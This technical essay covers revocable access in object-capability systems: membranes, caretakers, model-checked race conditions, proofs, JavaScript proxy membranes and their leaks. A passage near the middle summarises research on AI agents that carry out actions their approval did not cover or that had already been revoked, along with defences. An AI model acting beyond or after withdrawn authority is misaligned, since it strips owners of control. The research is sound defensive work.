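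Shapiro proposed the name "causal dependency membrane" for the stricter version. He concluded that L4 "*must not* implement membranes", because a kernel that did so would impose one revocation policy on every program. He accepted that the kernel might offer a supporting mechanism, but doubted this would help much, since an application would still have to define the policy.

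## Model checking and proofs of the two patterns

So far, the case for the membrane relies on reading the code and reasoning about it. A model checker tests such reasoning by exploring every state that a simplified version of the system can reach. If any state breaks a stated rule, the checker prints the steps that led to that state.

Murray's *Analysing Object-Capability Security* (2008) applied the model checker FDR to membranes with and without a way to revoke access. Stefan and Mitchell's *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ* (2011) repeated the tests with another checker, Murphi, and added the caretaker. Both studies mainly tested whether anything could be forwarded after revocation, and they did so in two settings. In the sequential setting, only one object runs at a time, as in Joe-E or in Caja, Google's secure subset of JavaScript. In the concurrent setting, every object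 is a separate process that can act at any moment, as in the operating systems EROS and seL4.

### What the models contain

Murray's system has a client, a membrane and two objects behind the membrane. Each message is a call or a return and carries at most one reference. The client and the objects behind the membrane may do anything the system's rules allow, including passing on every reference they hold, so a membrane that works in this system doesn't depend on how they choose among those actions. FDR can only handle a finite number of states, so the model couldn't keep creating new wrappers without limit. Murray therefore used one membrane object to represent all the wrappers and forward calls to anything that any of them covered.

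He first modelled a membrane without revocation and checked whether the client could ever call a hidden object directly. FDR found no way for it to do so in either setting. He then added a boolean, stored in its own object, that the membrane checks before each call, and a revoker that changes it. He required that the membrane make no further calls once the revoker has returned.

Stefan and Mitchell gave their model a clock that stamps every message and every change to the boolean. Let F be the forwarder (their name for the caretaker), E the object that holds the boolean, ν(E) its value, τ(E) the time it last changed, and τ(m) the time at which a message m was sent. The rule is then

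¬∃m : sender(m) = F ∧ ¬ν(E) ∧ τ(E) < τ(m)

or, in words, there is no message that the forwarder sent after the boolean became false. In the sequential setting the network holds one message at a time, and in the concurrent one it holds between two and four.

Neither checker found a violation in the sequential setting. Murray's result is more reassuring because his sequential model lets objects answer calls out of order, which Joe-E and Caja forbid. Removing those extra behaviours cannot introduce a violation.

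### Revocation between the check and the forwarding

In the concurrent setting both checkers found the same fault. Murphi's version takes six steps:

1. Bob calls the forwarder.
2. The forwarder asks E whether access is enabled.
3. E answers "true".
4. Alice tells the gate to revoke, and the gate sets E to false.
5. E confirms the change to the gate, and the gate confirms it to Alice.
6. The forwarder, still relying on the answer from step 3, sends Bob's call to Carol.

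Alice has her confirmation at step 5, but Carol receives a call from Bob afterwards. Security researchers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use fault. It lets through only calls that had already passed the check, so Bob can't go on using Carol indefinitely. But even one late call can do harm. For example, if Alice waits for the confirmation and then moves confidential papers into the directory, Bob's call may arrive after the move and read them.

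The membrane without a switch passed in both settings, so the fault lies in the revocation, not the wrapping. Stefan and Mitchell describe their model as similar to Murray's, so the agreement between the two checkers is useful evidence, but weaker than if the models were unrelated. They also reproduced the fault in running code, with the forwarder, the gate and Carol in three separate E processes.

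### A revocation that arrives late

Stefan and Mitchell then removed the clock from their rule, so that it prohibited any message from the forwarder from being on the network while the boolean was false. Murphi found another violation. Alice sends her revocation before Bob makes his call, but her message is delayed. The forwarder queries E, which still returns "true", and the revocation takes effect only as the forwarder sends Bob's call to Carol.

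If Bob can delay Alice's messages, for example by flooding the network or interfering with the operating system's scheduler, he keeps his access for as long as the delay lasts. Stefan and Mitchell class this as a denial-of-service attack and note that Murray's study did not find it. Murray's rule could not have detected the attack, because the rule applies only after the revoker has returned. If a message is delayed forever, the revocation is lost, as Miller warned.

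### Putting the check and the forwarding in one object

To close the gap between check and forwarding, Stefan and Mitchell moved both into a single object, the forwarding gate. In the version for ordinary E, the code is:

    def forwardingGate(target) {
        var enabled := true
        def fgate {
            to toggle() { enabled := !enabled }
            to forward(verb, args) {
                if (enabled) { E.call(target, verb, args) }
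                else { throw("Forwarding disabled") }
            }
        }
        return fgate
    }

Bob still holds a forwarder, but it only packages his message and passes it to `fgate`. The gate handles one message at a time, so it cannot process a revocation between checking `enabled` and forwarding the call. Murphi explored 13,720,000 states of this design without finding a violation.

The repair does not prevent late revocations, because `toggle` is still a message that Bob may be able to delay. Stefan and Mitchell suggest merging Alice and the gate into one object, so that she can change the boolean without sending a message. But if she also wants a supervisor to be able to revoke access, the supervisor must still send a message. The repair also does not affect any call that Carol has already received.

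If Alice sends a `toggle` message, gets no confirmation and sends it again, the second message may restore the access that the first one withdrew. Miller's gate avoids this problem because it has separate `enable` and `disable` methods, and disabling twice has the same effect as disabling once.

Stefan and Mitchell say their attacks "do not extend to the full E". They wrote the attacks in the part of the language that sends messages asynchronously, and they treated the boolean as if it were on another machine, so the forwarder had to wait for an answer. In the full language, objects on the same event loop can call each other directly, and the loop finishes one event before it starts the next. Miller's caretaker reads its variable and forwards the call within a single event, so a revocation can't happen between the two steps. A programmer who moves the variable to another machine, perhaps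 to let several caretakers share one switch, reintroduces the fault.

### When access rights are plain text

Stefan and Mitchell also attacked a real file system, Tahoe-LAFS. Its access rights are long random strings, and anyone who knows the string for a file or directory can access it. Some strings allow reading and writing, others only reading. According to the system's designers, someone with read-only access to a directory can get only read-only access to its contents, the same kind of protection that sense keys gave in KeyKOS.

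Suppose Alice can write to a directory and Bob can only read it. Alice saves the string that gives her read-write access to the directory as text in a new file there. Bob is allowed to read the file, so he can copy the string and use it to write to the directory. Stefan and Mitchell confirmed this on Tahoe-LAFS's public test network.

The attack needs help from somebody who already has write access, and if Alice could email Bob, she could send him the string anyway. The attack matters when the read-only boundary is supposed to be the only connection between Alice and Bob. Boebert's 1984 attack worked the same way.

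A membrane must therefore distinguish references from data, because text that works as an access right passes through it unwrapped. Tahoe-LAFS cannot do this. E can, except where a program has turned a reference into a web-style address. If one of Carol's files contains such an address, Miller's membrane passes it to Bob as data. If Bob can connect to it, he gets a reference that Alice's switch does not control.

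### A proof that covers any client

Both model-checking studies examined a few objects in a fixed starting arrangement. In 2017, Swasey and colleagues instead used OCPL, a logic for proving statements about programs of any size. They checked all their proofs with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens had earlier proved particular programs safe, but none as complex as a membrane.

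OCPL divides memory locations into private ones, which only the trusted code may touch, and public ones. It calls a value *low* if no code can extract a private location from it. A number is low. A function is low if, whenever it receives a low argument and returns, its result is low too. The central theorem, called robust safety, says that if

{true} e {x. lowval(x)}

holds, meaning that the trusted code *e* has been proved to return only low values, then *e* can run inside any untrusted program without one of its internal checks ever failing. Nobody has to read the untrusted program.

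The theorem assumes that the untrusted program contains no memory addresses, which rules out forged pointers, and that the language's built-in operators produce low values from low values. The language is a small one that Swasey and colleagues defined for the purpose, with functions, mutable memory and concurrent threads.

Their caretaker avoids the race by using a lock. In outline:

    wrapped call:  take lock; stop unless enabled; call f; release lock
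    disable:       take lock; enabled := false; release lock

A wrapped call holds the lock from the check until `f` has finished. `disable` needs the same lock, so it can't take effect between the check and the call or return while a call is running. This is stricter than the rules in the two model-checking studies, which would let a call forwarded before revocation continue afterwards.

Swasey and colleagues prove that untrusted code can use this caretaker's wrapped functions only while a condition the programmer chooses holds. After `disable` returns, the trusted code has sole access to the protected memory and may break the condition until it enables access again. In their example, the condition is that a memory cell holds an even number. The trusted code disables the caretaker, writes 1, writes 0 and enables the caretaker again. They prove that no client can read the 1.

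The lock can make operations wait forever. If `f` calls an object that Bob supplied and that object never returns, `disable` never gets the lock, though everyone else's calls through the caretaker wait as well. If `f` calls back through the same caretaker, it waits for a lock it already holds. Taken literally, the code also lets Bob prevent Alice from restoring access, because a call he makes after the revocation stops at the check without releasing the lock, which `enable` needs. None of this contradicts the proof, which shows that certain things can't go wrong but not that every operation finishes.

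In an appendix, Swasey, Garg and Dreyer give a shorter caretaker consisting only of a lock. Alice takes the lock to disable access and releases it to enable access. While she holds it, Bob's calls wait instead of failing. Both versions satisfy the same specification, which defines what a revoked client can't do but not whether the client gets an error or hangs.

Their membrane is separate work and cannot be revoked. It takes two functions, one that translates memory locations on the way out and one that translates them on the way in, and extends both to every kind of value. For a function, it translates the argument, runs the original and translates the result, much as Miller's wrapper does. To do this, it must be able to tell whether each value is a function, a location or plain data, which Tahoe-LAFS cannot do.

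The membrane that Swasey and colleagues prove safe resembles the one in Caja. A table pairs each private location with a public "shadow". The membrane replaces a private location with its shadow on the way out and replaces the shadow with the original on the way back in. They prove that everything the membrane sends out is low, so untrusted code never obtains a private location. They note that their specification doesn't guarantee that wrapping the same location twice gives the same shadow.

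The 2017 paper proves revocation for a set of functions that the programmer wraps by hand. It also proves that everything crossing a boundary is wrapped, but it does not combine the two results into a proof of Miller's revocable membrane. Its specifications are designed to combine, so such a proof may be possible. That proof would still not cover references that escape in an error, because the paper's language has no exceptions and code that fails stops.

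### Proofs from 2026

Much of the newer work on capabilities and untrusted code concerns processors. *Cerisier* (2026) gives a logic for attestation on hardware that enforces capabilities. Attestation lets a program prove to others what code it is running. *Griotte* (2026) deals with verified compartments on capability hardware. These proofs concern how a processor handles capabilities, several layers below a caretaker written in E or JavaScript.

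The race between check and use also occurs in software agents built on language models. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes agents that read an approval, prepare an action and carry it out later, by which time the owner may have withdrawn the approval. Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen security advisories from three agent products, for flaws that have since been fixed. In twelve cases the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting the approved script.

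His remedy follows the same principle as the forwarding gate. The component that makes the change permanent also checks the authority for it, in one indivisible step. In tests with LangChain, a framework for building agents, the remedy blocked 28 writes that the framework's normal route carried out without authority. Machine-checked proofs in Lean, another proof assistant, show that his model commits nothing without a complete and current justification. The proofs assume that every protected action goes through the checking component and that the services issuing approvals are honest.

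Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, address a problem closer to the late revocation. An agent's work may be spread over queues, scheduled jobs and outside services, some of which have not yet been notified that its authority is gone. Their protocol first withdraws the authority centrally, then has each service set up its own fence to block further actions that depend on it. In their tests, an action the agent had scheduled earlier still went through when the authority was withdrawn without the fences, and adding the fences stopped it. The tests used no real outside services.

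The protocol reports that the authority is dead only when every registered service has supplied evidence. If any evidence is missing, it returns "indeterminate", however long it has waited. Alice has the same difficulty when her revocation message gets no reply, because she can't tell whether Bob has lost his access. Zhu and Wang's proofs hold only for registered services that report what they have accepted.

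### What the proofs leave out

The results on caretakers and membranes, like the object-capability model itself, leave out covert and side channels. In *Analysing the Information Flow Properties of Object-Capability Patterns*, Murray and Lowe (2009) partly address covert channels by showing how FDR can find them in a pattern without the analyst listing every possible mechanism beforehand. FDR can still find only channels that the model includes, so checking a model with no processor cache will not reveal a leak through one.

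The results also concern models, or programs in a small language, and an implementation can fail in ways that these do not represent. Murray warns that his method has trouble with recursive calls, in which a security object is called again before it has finished the first call. He cites a fault of this kind that David Wagner had reported in March 2008 in a working implementation of the sealer-unsealer. This pattern locks a reference in a box that only the matching unsealer can open. The pattern had passed Murray's check in a sequential model once he excluded calls that return out of order.

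## Membranes built from JavaScript proxies

E's caretaker can forward any message because its `match` clause catches them all. JavaScript had nothing equivalent until the 2015 edition of its standard added proxies, so programmers wrote a separate caretaker for each kind of object. Van Cutsem, in *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps*, the slides for a 2026 security course, still teaches the handwritten kind. His example is a log that one module, Bob, may read until the application's main code withdraws the access. With one variable renamed, the code is:

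    function makeRevokableLog(log) {
      function revoke() { log = null; }
      let forwarder = {
        write(msg) { log.write(msg); },
        read() { return log.read(); }
      };
      return harden([forwarder, revoke]);
    }

This is Miller and Shapiro's caretaker with the methods written out. (`harden` makes an object and everything reachable from it unchangeable.) If the log later gains a `size` method, somebody has to add it to the caretaker too.

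### Proxies and their traps

A proxy is a built-in kind of object whose creator supplies the code for the operations on it. The expression `new Proxy(target, handler)` takes an existing object, the target, and a second object, the handler. The handler's methods are called traps, and each one replaces a single operation:

| Bob's code | What the engine runs |
|---|---|
| `p.x` | `handler.get(target, "x", p)` |
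| `p.x = 1` | `handler.set(target, "x", 1, p)` |
| `"x" in p` | `handler.has(target, "x")` |
| `delete p.x` | `handler.deleteProperty(target, "x")` |
| `p(1)` | `handler.apply(target, undefined, [1])` |

If the handler has no trap for an operation, the engine performs the operation on the target. The built-in `Reflect` object has a function for each trap that performs the same operation, so a trap can run a check and then call that function on the target.

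The traps belong to the handler, which Bob can't reach through the proxy. If he calls a method of Carol's named `get`, the engine looks it up like any other method and doesn't confuse it with the `get` trap. Van Cutsem and Miller, in *On the design of the ECMAScript Reflection API* (2012), give this separation as a reason for having a handler. Mozilla's engine already had a method for intercepting calls to undefined methods, but it shared a namespace with the application's own methods and could intercept only calls.

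A JavaScript method call takes two steps, and both matter for revocation. To evaluate `p.open("budget.txt")` on a proxy `p`, the engine first looks up `open`, which runs the proxy's `get` trap and returns a function. It then calls that function with `this` set to the proxy.

### Proxy.revocable, a caretaker in the language

`Proxy.revocable` takes the same two arguments and returns a plain object with two properties, the proxy and a function that switches it off:

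    const { proxy, revoke } = Proxy.revocable(carol, {});
    bob.use(proxy);
    revoke();

The empty handler has no traps, so until Alice calls `revoke`, every operation goes straight to Carol. Afterwards, every operation that could run a trap throws a `TypeError`. A test file from V8 (2015), the engine in Chrome, checks that the operations for all thirteen traps in the finished standard fail. MDN's reference page *Proxy.revocable()* states that revocation is permanent and that calling `revoke` again has no effect. Alice therefore can't suspend Bob's access and restore it later, as she could with Miller's gate. The engine also removes the target and the handler from the revoked proxy, so it can reclaim Carol's memory even if Bob keeps the proxy.

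A few harmless operations still work on a revoked proxy. `typeof proxy` returns "object" as before, because it never runs a trap. *IsArray, IsCallable, IsConstructor, IsRegExp should all throw*, a bug report kept by the JavaScript standards committee TC39, criticised a draft as inconsistent. Some internal checks on a revoked proxy threw an error, while others still revealed whether the original target was a function.

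The two-step method call creates a worse leak than anything in E. In the course slides, `makeLog` returns an object whose functions reach the stored messages through an enclosed variable. Suppose Alice protects such a log with the built-in caretaker:

    const log = makeLog();
    const { proxy, revoke } = Proxy.revocable(log, {});

    const write = proxy.write;    // Bob
    revoke();                     // Alice

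    proxy.write("hello");         // TypeError
    write("hello");               // still works

Bob's first line looks up `write` without calling it, and the proxy returns the log's own function. He can still call that function after access is revoked, because the call doesn't go through the proxy. In E, Bob can't do this because a method is not an object he can keep. The handwritten caretaker is also safe, because the `write` Bob gets from it is the caretaker's own function, which reads the `log` variable on every call.

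Bob can also get a direct reference to Carol if one of her methods returns her using something other than `this`, such as a variable name. Van Cutsem and Miller warn that a method ending with `return this` causes this leak, but by their own account of method calls, `this` is the proxy when Bob calls through it, so he gets the proxy back.

### A small membrane

Wrapping everything a lookup returns, including functions, closes both leaks. The membrane below does this for property reads, property writes and function calls.

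    function makeMembrane(root) {
      let revoked = false;
      const toClient = new WeakMap();
      const toOwner = new WeakMap();

      function wrap(value, out, back) {
        if (Object(value) !== value) return value;      // data
        if (out.has(value)) return out.get(value);
        const dummy = typeof value === "function" ? => {} : {};
        const wrapper = new Proxy(dummy, makeHandler(value, out, back));
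        out.set(value, wrapper);
        back.set(wrapper, value);
        return wrapper;
      }

      function makeHandler(real, out, back) {
        const bring = v => wrap(v, back, out);
        const run = action => {
          if (revoked) throw new TypeError("revoked");
          try { return wrap(action(), out, back); }
          catch (e) { throw wrap(e, out, back); }
        };
        return {
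          get: (dummy, key) => run(() => Reflect.get(real, key)),
          set: (dummy, key, value) =>
            run(() => Reflect.set(real, key, bring(value))),
          apply: (dummy, self, args) =>
            run(() => Reflect.apply(real, bring(self), args.map(bring)))
        };
      }

      return {
        wrapper: wrap(root, toClient, toOwner),
        revoke() { revoked = true; }
      };
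    }

The `wrap` function does what Miller's did in E, with two additions. The first is a pair of WeakMaps, which are tables whose keys are objects and whose entries do not by themselves keep those keys in memory. `toClient` holds what to hand over when an object travels from the owner side to the client side, and `toOwner` does the same for the other direction. The parameter `out` is the table for the direction a value is travelling, and `back` is the other table.

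When `wrap` makes a wrapper, it records the pair in both tables. The entry in `out` gives the object the same wrapper the next time it crosses. The entry in `back` maps the wrapper to the original object if the wrapper returns. A single lookup therefore handles both an object that has crossed before and one that is returning to its original side, the two cases that Miller's E code left out.

The other addition is an empty `dummy`, which serves as the proxy's target in place of the real object. Only the handler holds a reference to the real object. If the real object is a function, the dummy must be one too, because a proxy can be called only if its target can.

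Each trap goes through `run`, which checks the flag, performs the operation on the real object and wraps the result. It also wraps errors, which E's version let through unwrapped. Values that Bob supplies go through `bring`, which is `wrap` with the tables swapped.

### Three linked objects

Suppose Alice has a directory, a file and a draft of the file, linked in a circle:

    const dir = { name: "accounts" };
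    const file = { name: "budget.txt", parent: dir };
    const draft = { text: "v1", file: file };
    dir.latest = draft;

    const { wrapper: dirW, revoke } = makeMembrane(dir);

Alice gives Bob `dirW`. At this point the membrane has made one wrapper, and Bob's use of it creates the others:

    const draftW = dirW.latest;
    const fileW = draftW.file;
    draftW.text;                // "v1"
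    fileW.parent === dirW;      // true
    dirW.pinned = fileW;

Bob's first line runs the `get` trap with the key "latest". The flag is false, so `Reflect.get` fetches the real draft. `wrap` doesn't find it in `toClient`, makes a wrapper and records the pair. The second line does the same for the file. The third returns a string, which passes unchanged.

In the fourth line, `Reflect.get` returns the real directory. That object is already in `toClient`, so Bob receives the wrapper he started with and the comparison is true. In the last line, `bring` looks up `fileW` in `toOwner` and finds the real file. Alice's directory now has a `pinned` property that refers to her unwrapped file. There are now three wrappers, and each table has three entries.

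When Bob passes in a function, Alice's side receives a wrapper for it. If he runs `dirW.onSave = f => { saved = f; }` and Alice's code later calls `dir.onSave(file)`, the wrapper's `apply` trap runs with the tables reversed. It finds the file in `toClient`, so Bob's function receives `fileW`, which he already had.

Alice then calls `revoke()`. Reading `draftW.text` or setting `fileW.parent` now throws an error. Calling any method that Bob stored in a variable beforehand also throws an error, because he stored a wrapper. Alice's call to `dir.onSave` fails as well.

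Promises, JavaScript's objects for results that arrive later, complicate revocation. Suppose Bob is awaiting a promise from Alice's side when she revokes his access. When the result arrives, it is delivered by calling a wrapper for one of Bob's functions, and the wrapper throws. Bob gets neither the result nor an error, so his code waits forever. The error becomes an unhandled rejection on Alice's side, which by default ends a Node.js process. An owner who uses a membrane in a server has to catch such errors, or a client could crash the server by awaiting a promise when its access is revoked.

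### Private state and the receiver

JavaScript programmers often store an object's private data in a WeakMap with the object itself as the key. In Rauschmayer, in *Aren’t membranes incompatible with private data via WeakMaps?*, the example is a `Countdown` class that stores a number this way and runs an action when the number reaches zero. Its `dec` method begins:

    let counter = _counter.get(this);
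    if (counter < 1) return;
    counter--;
    _counter.set(this, counter);

When a lone revocable proxy wraps a countdown, Bob's call to `dec` runs with `this` set to the proxy, which is not a key in the table. The lookup returns `undefined`, subtracting one gives `NaN` (JavaScript's "not a number"), and the method stores that under the proxy. The number never reaches zero and the action never runs, but JavaScript reports no error. Methods of built-in objects such as `Map` and `Date` do throw an error when `this` is a proxy.

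Miller replied to Rauschmayer that a membrane does not have this problem. Bob's call runs the `apply` trap, which receives the wrapper as `self`. The trap passes it through `bring`, so the real `dec` runs with the real countdown as `this` and finds its entry in the table. Bob's lookup works even if Alice passes the table itself across the membrane, because the membrane unwraps both the table and the key before the real lookup. Both cases depend on unwrapping the receiver. Miller's E code would wrap it again, which would break every class written in this style.

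`Proxy.revocable` with an empty handler suits fewer objects than its documentation suggests. It works as a caretaker for objects that keep their state in ordinary properties. It breaks objects whose methods use `this` to look up state in a private table, and it leaks the methods of objects that keep their state in an enclosed variable.

### Frozen objects and the dummy target

JavaScript lets a program freeze an object so that no code can add, remove or change its properties. Other code can then rely on those properties staying the same, for instance by reading one once and storing its value. A proxy whose traps could return anything would undermine this, so the engine checks each trap's result against the target and throws an error if they conflict. For a frozen property, the `get` trap must return exactly the value that the target holds.

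Van Cutsem and Miller state the rule formally for a small model language. Let *t* be the target, *h* the handler, *w* the handler's `get` trap and *s* the name of an unchangeable property. Then

(proxy t h)[s] → v  only if  w t s → v  and  t[s] → v

The check would be useless if the target could misreport its properties. The argument that it can't is by induction. A proxy's target must exist before the proxy, so a chain of proxies must end in an ordinary object, and ordinary objects obey the rules. Each proxy in the chain can then rely on its target.

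This rule causes a problem for membranes. Suppose the code above used `dir` as the proxy's target and Alice had frozen it. When Bob reads `dirW.latest`, the trap returns a wrapper for the draft. The wrapper and the draft stored in the target are different objects, so the engine throws an error and Bob can't read the property. The trap could avoid the error by returning the draft itself, but that would give Bob direct access to it, bypassing the membrane. An empty dummy target has no frozen properties, so nothing the trap returns can conflict with it.

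In the 2012 mailing-list thread *Membranes, unmediated access to objects through Object.getPrototypeOf* (Bruant, Van Cutsem and Miller), David Bruant raised this choice with the designers. He objected that a dummy for every object would double the memory a membrane needs. Van Cutsem answered that the membrane makes dummies only for objects that cross it, and that a dummy refers to a large value instead of copying it. Bruant accepted that the memory overhead was lower than he had thought.

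Bruant also proposed relaxing the rule so that a trap could return any proxy that leads to the right object. The Racket language does this for its own proxies. Van Cutsem and Miller objected that reading an unchangeable property twice could then yield two different objects. Miller expected array searches, `switch` statements and WeakMap lookups to fail once a membrane was in place, because they all rely on object identity.

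The first version of the design, described in *Proxies* (Van Cutsem and Miller 2010), handled frozen objects more crudely. Trying to freeze a proxy triggered a special trap, and the handler could either refuse or supply a list of properties. If it supplied the list, the proxy became an ordinary object and the engine never called the handler again. A membrane's switch would have had no effect on such an object, although it would still have worked on any wrappers stored in the object's properties.

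If the proxy's target is an empty dummy, Bob can read a frozen property but can't find out that it is frozen, because JavaScript doesn't allow a proxy to report a property as frozen unless its target has the same frozen property. A more faithful membrane copies the property to the dummy just before Bob inspects it, with a wrapper as the value. It also freezes the dummy if the real object is frozen.

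The difficulty also arises when the owner changes an object later. Alexander Vincent, who maintains a membrane library, wanted untrusted code to be able to add properties that only it could see. He reported in *Proxies and preventExtensions* (Vincent and Van Cutsem, 2016) that his proxies worked until somebody on the protected side called `Object.preventExtensions` on a target. From then on, listing the proxy's properties threw an error, although the client had done nothing. Van Cutsem replied that using a dummy target was the only technique he knew for proxies that must do more than their real targets allow.

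### Prototypes and equality

A JavaScript object inherits from another object, called its prototype. All of Alice's files might inherit their `write` method from one prototype. If Bob obtained a direct reference to that prototype, he could replace `write` with a function of his own. The next time Alice's code wrote to any of these files, Bob's function would run with the unwrapped file as `this`.

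In the 2012 design, `Object.getPrototypeOf` ignored the handler and returned the prototype of the target, so a membrane that used real objects as targets would have given Bob exactly this reference. Van Cutsem and Miller avoided that by making each dummy inherit from a wrapped copy of the real prototype. The finished standard has a trap for the operation, and the small membrane needs only one more line in its handler:

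    getPrototypeOf: => run(() => Reflect.getPrototypeOf(real)),

Without this line, Bob gets the dummy's own prototype. Nothing leaks, but he sees the wrong answer. The same is true of the other operations that lack traps. `"latest" in dirW` is false, and `Object.keys(dirW)` is an empty list. After revocation these operations still return their wrong answers instead of failing. A complete membrane needs all thirteen traps, and Van Cutsem and Miller save themselves the repetition by making the handler a proxy too. The engine uses a handler in only one way, by looking up a trap on it, so one `get` trap on the handler sees every operation:

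    const handler = new Proxy({}, {
      get: (ignored, trapName) => (dummy, ...args) =>
        run(() => Reflect[trapName](real, ...args.map(bring)))
    });

The flag check is then in one place, so a programmer can't forget to include it for a rarely used operation. The dummy must still match the real object wherever the engine checks.

Proxies have no trap for `===`, which tests whether two references lead to the same object, so `dirW === dir` is always false. Van Cutsem and Miller left the trap out because the answer must never change and because comparing two objects should not give either one access to the other. Bob doesn't notice as long as he has only wrappers, since the tables give each object one wrapper and his comparisons give the same results as Alice's. Code that holds both a wrapper and the original object can tell them apart, including a client who had a bare reference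 before Alice set up the membrane and any trusted helper that works on both sides.

### One flag or many revokers

Nothing in the small membrane uses `Proxy.revocable`. Alice could instead create every wrapper with it, store the revokers in a list and call each one when she wants to end Bob's access. The two methods differ in more than speed:

| | One shared flag | One revoker per proxy |
|---|---|---|
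| Steps to revoke | One assignment | One call for each proxy |
| Extra work on each use | Every trap reads the flag | None |
| Extra memory before revocation | One variable | A function for each proxy, and a list of them |
| Memory after revocation | Each wrapper keeps its handler and dummy | The engine drops both |
| Operations without a trap | Still reach the dummy | Throw an error |
| Object returned by a call under way | Its new wrapper refuses everything | Its new proxy works |

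The last row is a security fault. Suppose one of Alice's methods revokes Bob's access and then returns a file. The loop through the revokers finishes before the membrane wraps the returned file, so Bob gets a new proxy whose revoker nobody will call. With the flag, every operation on the new proxy fails from the start. A membrane built on revokers therefore needs a flag too, and `wrap` must check it before creating a proxy.

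The flag's disadvantage is that setting it doesn't free memory. In the small membrane, each handler still refers to the real object, so a client who keeps one revoked wrapper can keep Alice's whole directory in memory. Van Cutsem and Miller recommend that a membrane drop its tables on revocation, but this helps only if the handlers find the real objects through the tables. Even then, a dummy keeps its fixed properties, because nobody can delete them. *On revoking access to the target of a proxy* (Bruant and Miller, 2012), another thread from the design period, used this memory problem to argue for building revocation into the language.

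The list of revokers keeps in memory every wrapper that Bob has thrown away because, as MDN explains, a revoker refers to its proxy until the revoker is called. Storing the revokers in a WeakMap would avoid this, but a program can't iterate over a WeakMap to call them all. Vincent's slides for *Mass Proxy Revocation* suggest a compromise in which a trap revokes its own proxy the next time a client uses that proxy.

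The proposal itself would let the engine do the work. Vincent (2022), in *Mass Proxy Revocation*, describes membranes with hundreds or thousands of proxies and proposes a shared "revocation signal":

    const signal = Proxy.createSignal();
    const p1 = new Proxy(dummy1, handler, { signal });
    const p2 = new Proxy(dummy2, handler, { signal });

    Proxy.finalizeSignal(signal);    // ends both

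The engine could then treat every proxy with that signal as revoked and reclaim what it refers to, without creating any revokers. This would save more in membranes with more than two sides, which Vincent also builds. To cut off one group of objects, such a membrane has to revoke the proxies inside that group and those that every other group holds for that group's objects. One signal for each combination of groups would replace all those revokers.

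TC39 accepted the proposal at Stage 1 on 1 December 2022, with Miller as one of its two champions. Stage 1 is early in TC39's process, which has a preliminary stage and five stages of maturity. In March 2026, a catalogue of proposals still listed this one at Stage 1, with no changes since the day it was accepted and no implementations in engines.

The proposal adds less security than its name suggests, because a program can already revoke any number of wrappers by setting one flag. It would, however, release memory and guarantee that no operation gets through because a handler lacks a trap for it. Vincent calls running hundreds of revokers in a row "painful" but gives no timings, and he notes in his slides that each revoker only clears two fields. The proposal also does not specify what should happen if a program creates a proxy with a signal that has already ended, as can happen when a call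 is still running at the time of revocation.

### Locking down the built-in objects first

The small membrane has a hole that none of these repairs closes. If Alice's code and Bob's run in the same ordinary JavaScript environment, they share its built-in objects, and either of them can change those. Before touching the directory, Bob runs:

    const stolen = [];
    const has = WeakMap.prototype.has;
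    WeakMap.prototype.has = function (key) {
      stolen.push(key);
      return has.call(this, key);
    };

Bob then reads `dirW.latest`. The membrane fetches the real draft, and `wrap` calls `out.has(value)` to check whether the draft has crossed before. That call now runs Bob's function, which stores the unwrapped draft in his array. The function does the same with everything else that crosses the membrane, and Alice's switch has no effect on these stored references.

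A membrane could save the original `has` before Bob's code runs and use only that, but Alice's other code would remain exposed. In the course slides, Bob replaces `Array.prototype.push`, which the log uses to store messages, with a function that discards them. The slides call this prototype poisoning. The same function could also give Bob access to the log's private array, since the engine passes it the array as `this`.

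JavaScript already rules out forged references and lets functions hide their variables. Van Cutsem lists three further conditions that the application has to meet:

- no global state that modules can change
- no shared objects whose methods a client can replace
- no module that starts out with access to files, the network or other powerful objects

Hardened JavaScript freezes the built-in objects and can run each module in a Compartment, an environment with its own global object that contains none of the powerful objects. The freezing must happen before any untrusted code runs, because if Bob has already changed `WeakMap.prototype`, freezing it makes his changes permanent.

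Alice must also harden the objects she shares. The membrane forwards assignments, so Bob can run `dirW.open = () => "nothing"` and replace the method for everyone who uses the directory. After she revokes his access, the directory's `open` is a wrapper that throws an error on every call. `Object.freeze` protects the directory's properties but not the functions stored in them, so Bob could still write `dirW.open.apply = ...`. The `harden` function freezes those functions too, along with everything else it can reach. Because hardened objects have frozen properties throughout, a membrane around them needs the dummy target.

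Van Cutsem's slides quote GitHub figures showing that advisories about malicious packages rose 69% from 2024 to 2025. The slides recommend LavaMoat, a tool that runs each package an application depends on in its own Compartment and uses a file that lists what each package may access. In his example, the file gives Bob's package access only to the console, and the program stops with an error when Bob's code tries to use the file system. This isolation must be in place before a membrane, because a package that can open files by itself can bypass Alice.

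None of this is part of standard JavaScript, which still has no portable way to isolate a module. Compartments are a Stage 1 proposal. Another proposal, ShadowRealm, would give each module a separate set of built-in objects, so Bob's changes to `WeakMap` would affect only his own copy. Browser frames already have separate built-ins, which causes what Van Cutsem calls "identity discontinuity": an array from one frame is not an instance of another frame's `Array`.

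## JavaScript membranes in use: Firefox, Figma and vm2

Firefox, the design tool Figma and the Node.js library vm2 all run untrusted JavaScript alongside their own and rely on a boundary between the two sets of objects. (Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, usually on servers.) In Firefox, the JavaScript engine maintains the boundary, while vm2 builds one from proxies. Figma first used a library for the boundary, then moved its plugins to a separate JavaScript engine.

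### Wrappers between pages

Mozilla wrote Firefox's user interface in JavaScript. That code has full control of the browser, as older add-ons did, and it constantly handles objects that belong to web pages. Mozilla's *Script Security* describes how the browser keeps the two apart. The engine divides its memory into compartments, for some years one for each page, and code can refer directly only to objects in its own compartment. When code tries to use an object in another compartment, the engine gives it a proxy for that object, called a cross-compartment wrapper. What the wrapper permits depends on how the two compartments are related:

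| Code that uses the object | Owner of the object | What the wrapper permits |
|---|---|---|
| A page | Another page with the same protocol, domain and port | Everything |
| A page | A page from a different site | A few properties of the window and its address |
| Browser code or an older add-on | A page | Everything, but by default without the page's own changes to built-in properties |
| A page | Browser code or an older add-on | Nothing, unless the owner exports a copy |

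Each wrapper serves one pair of compartments, so it doesn't have to check who is calling each time. ezyang's post on membranes gives these wrappers as the main example of the pattern in everyday use.

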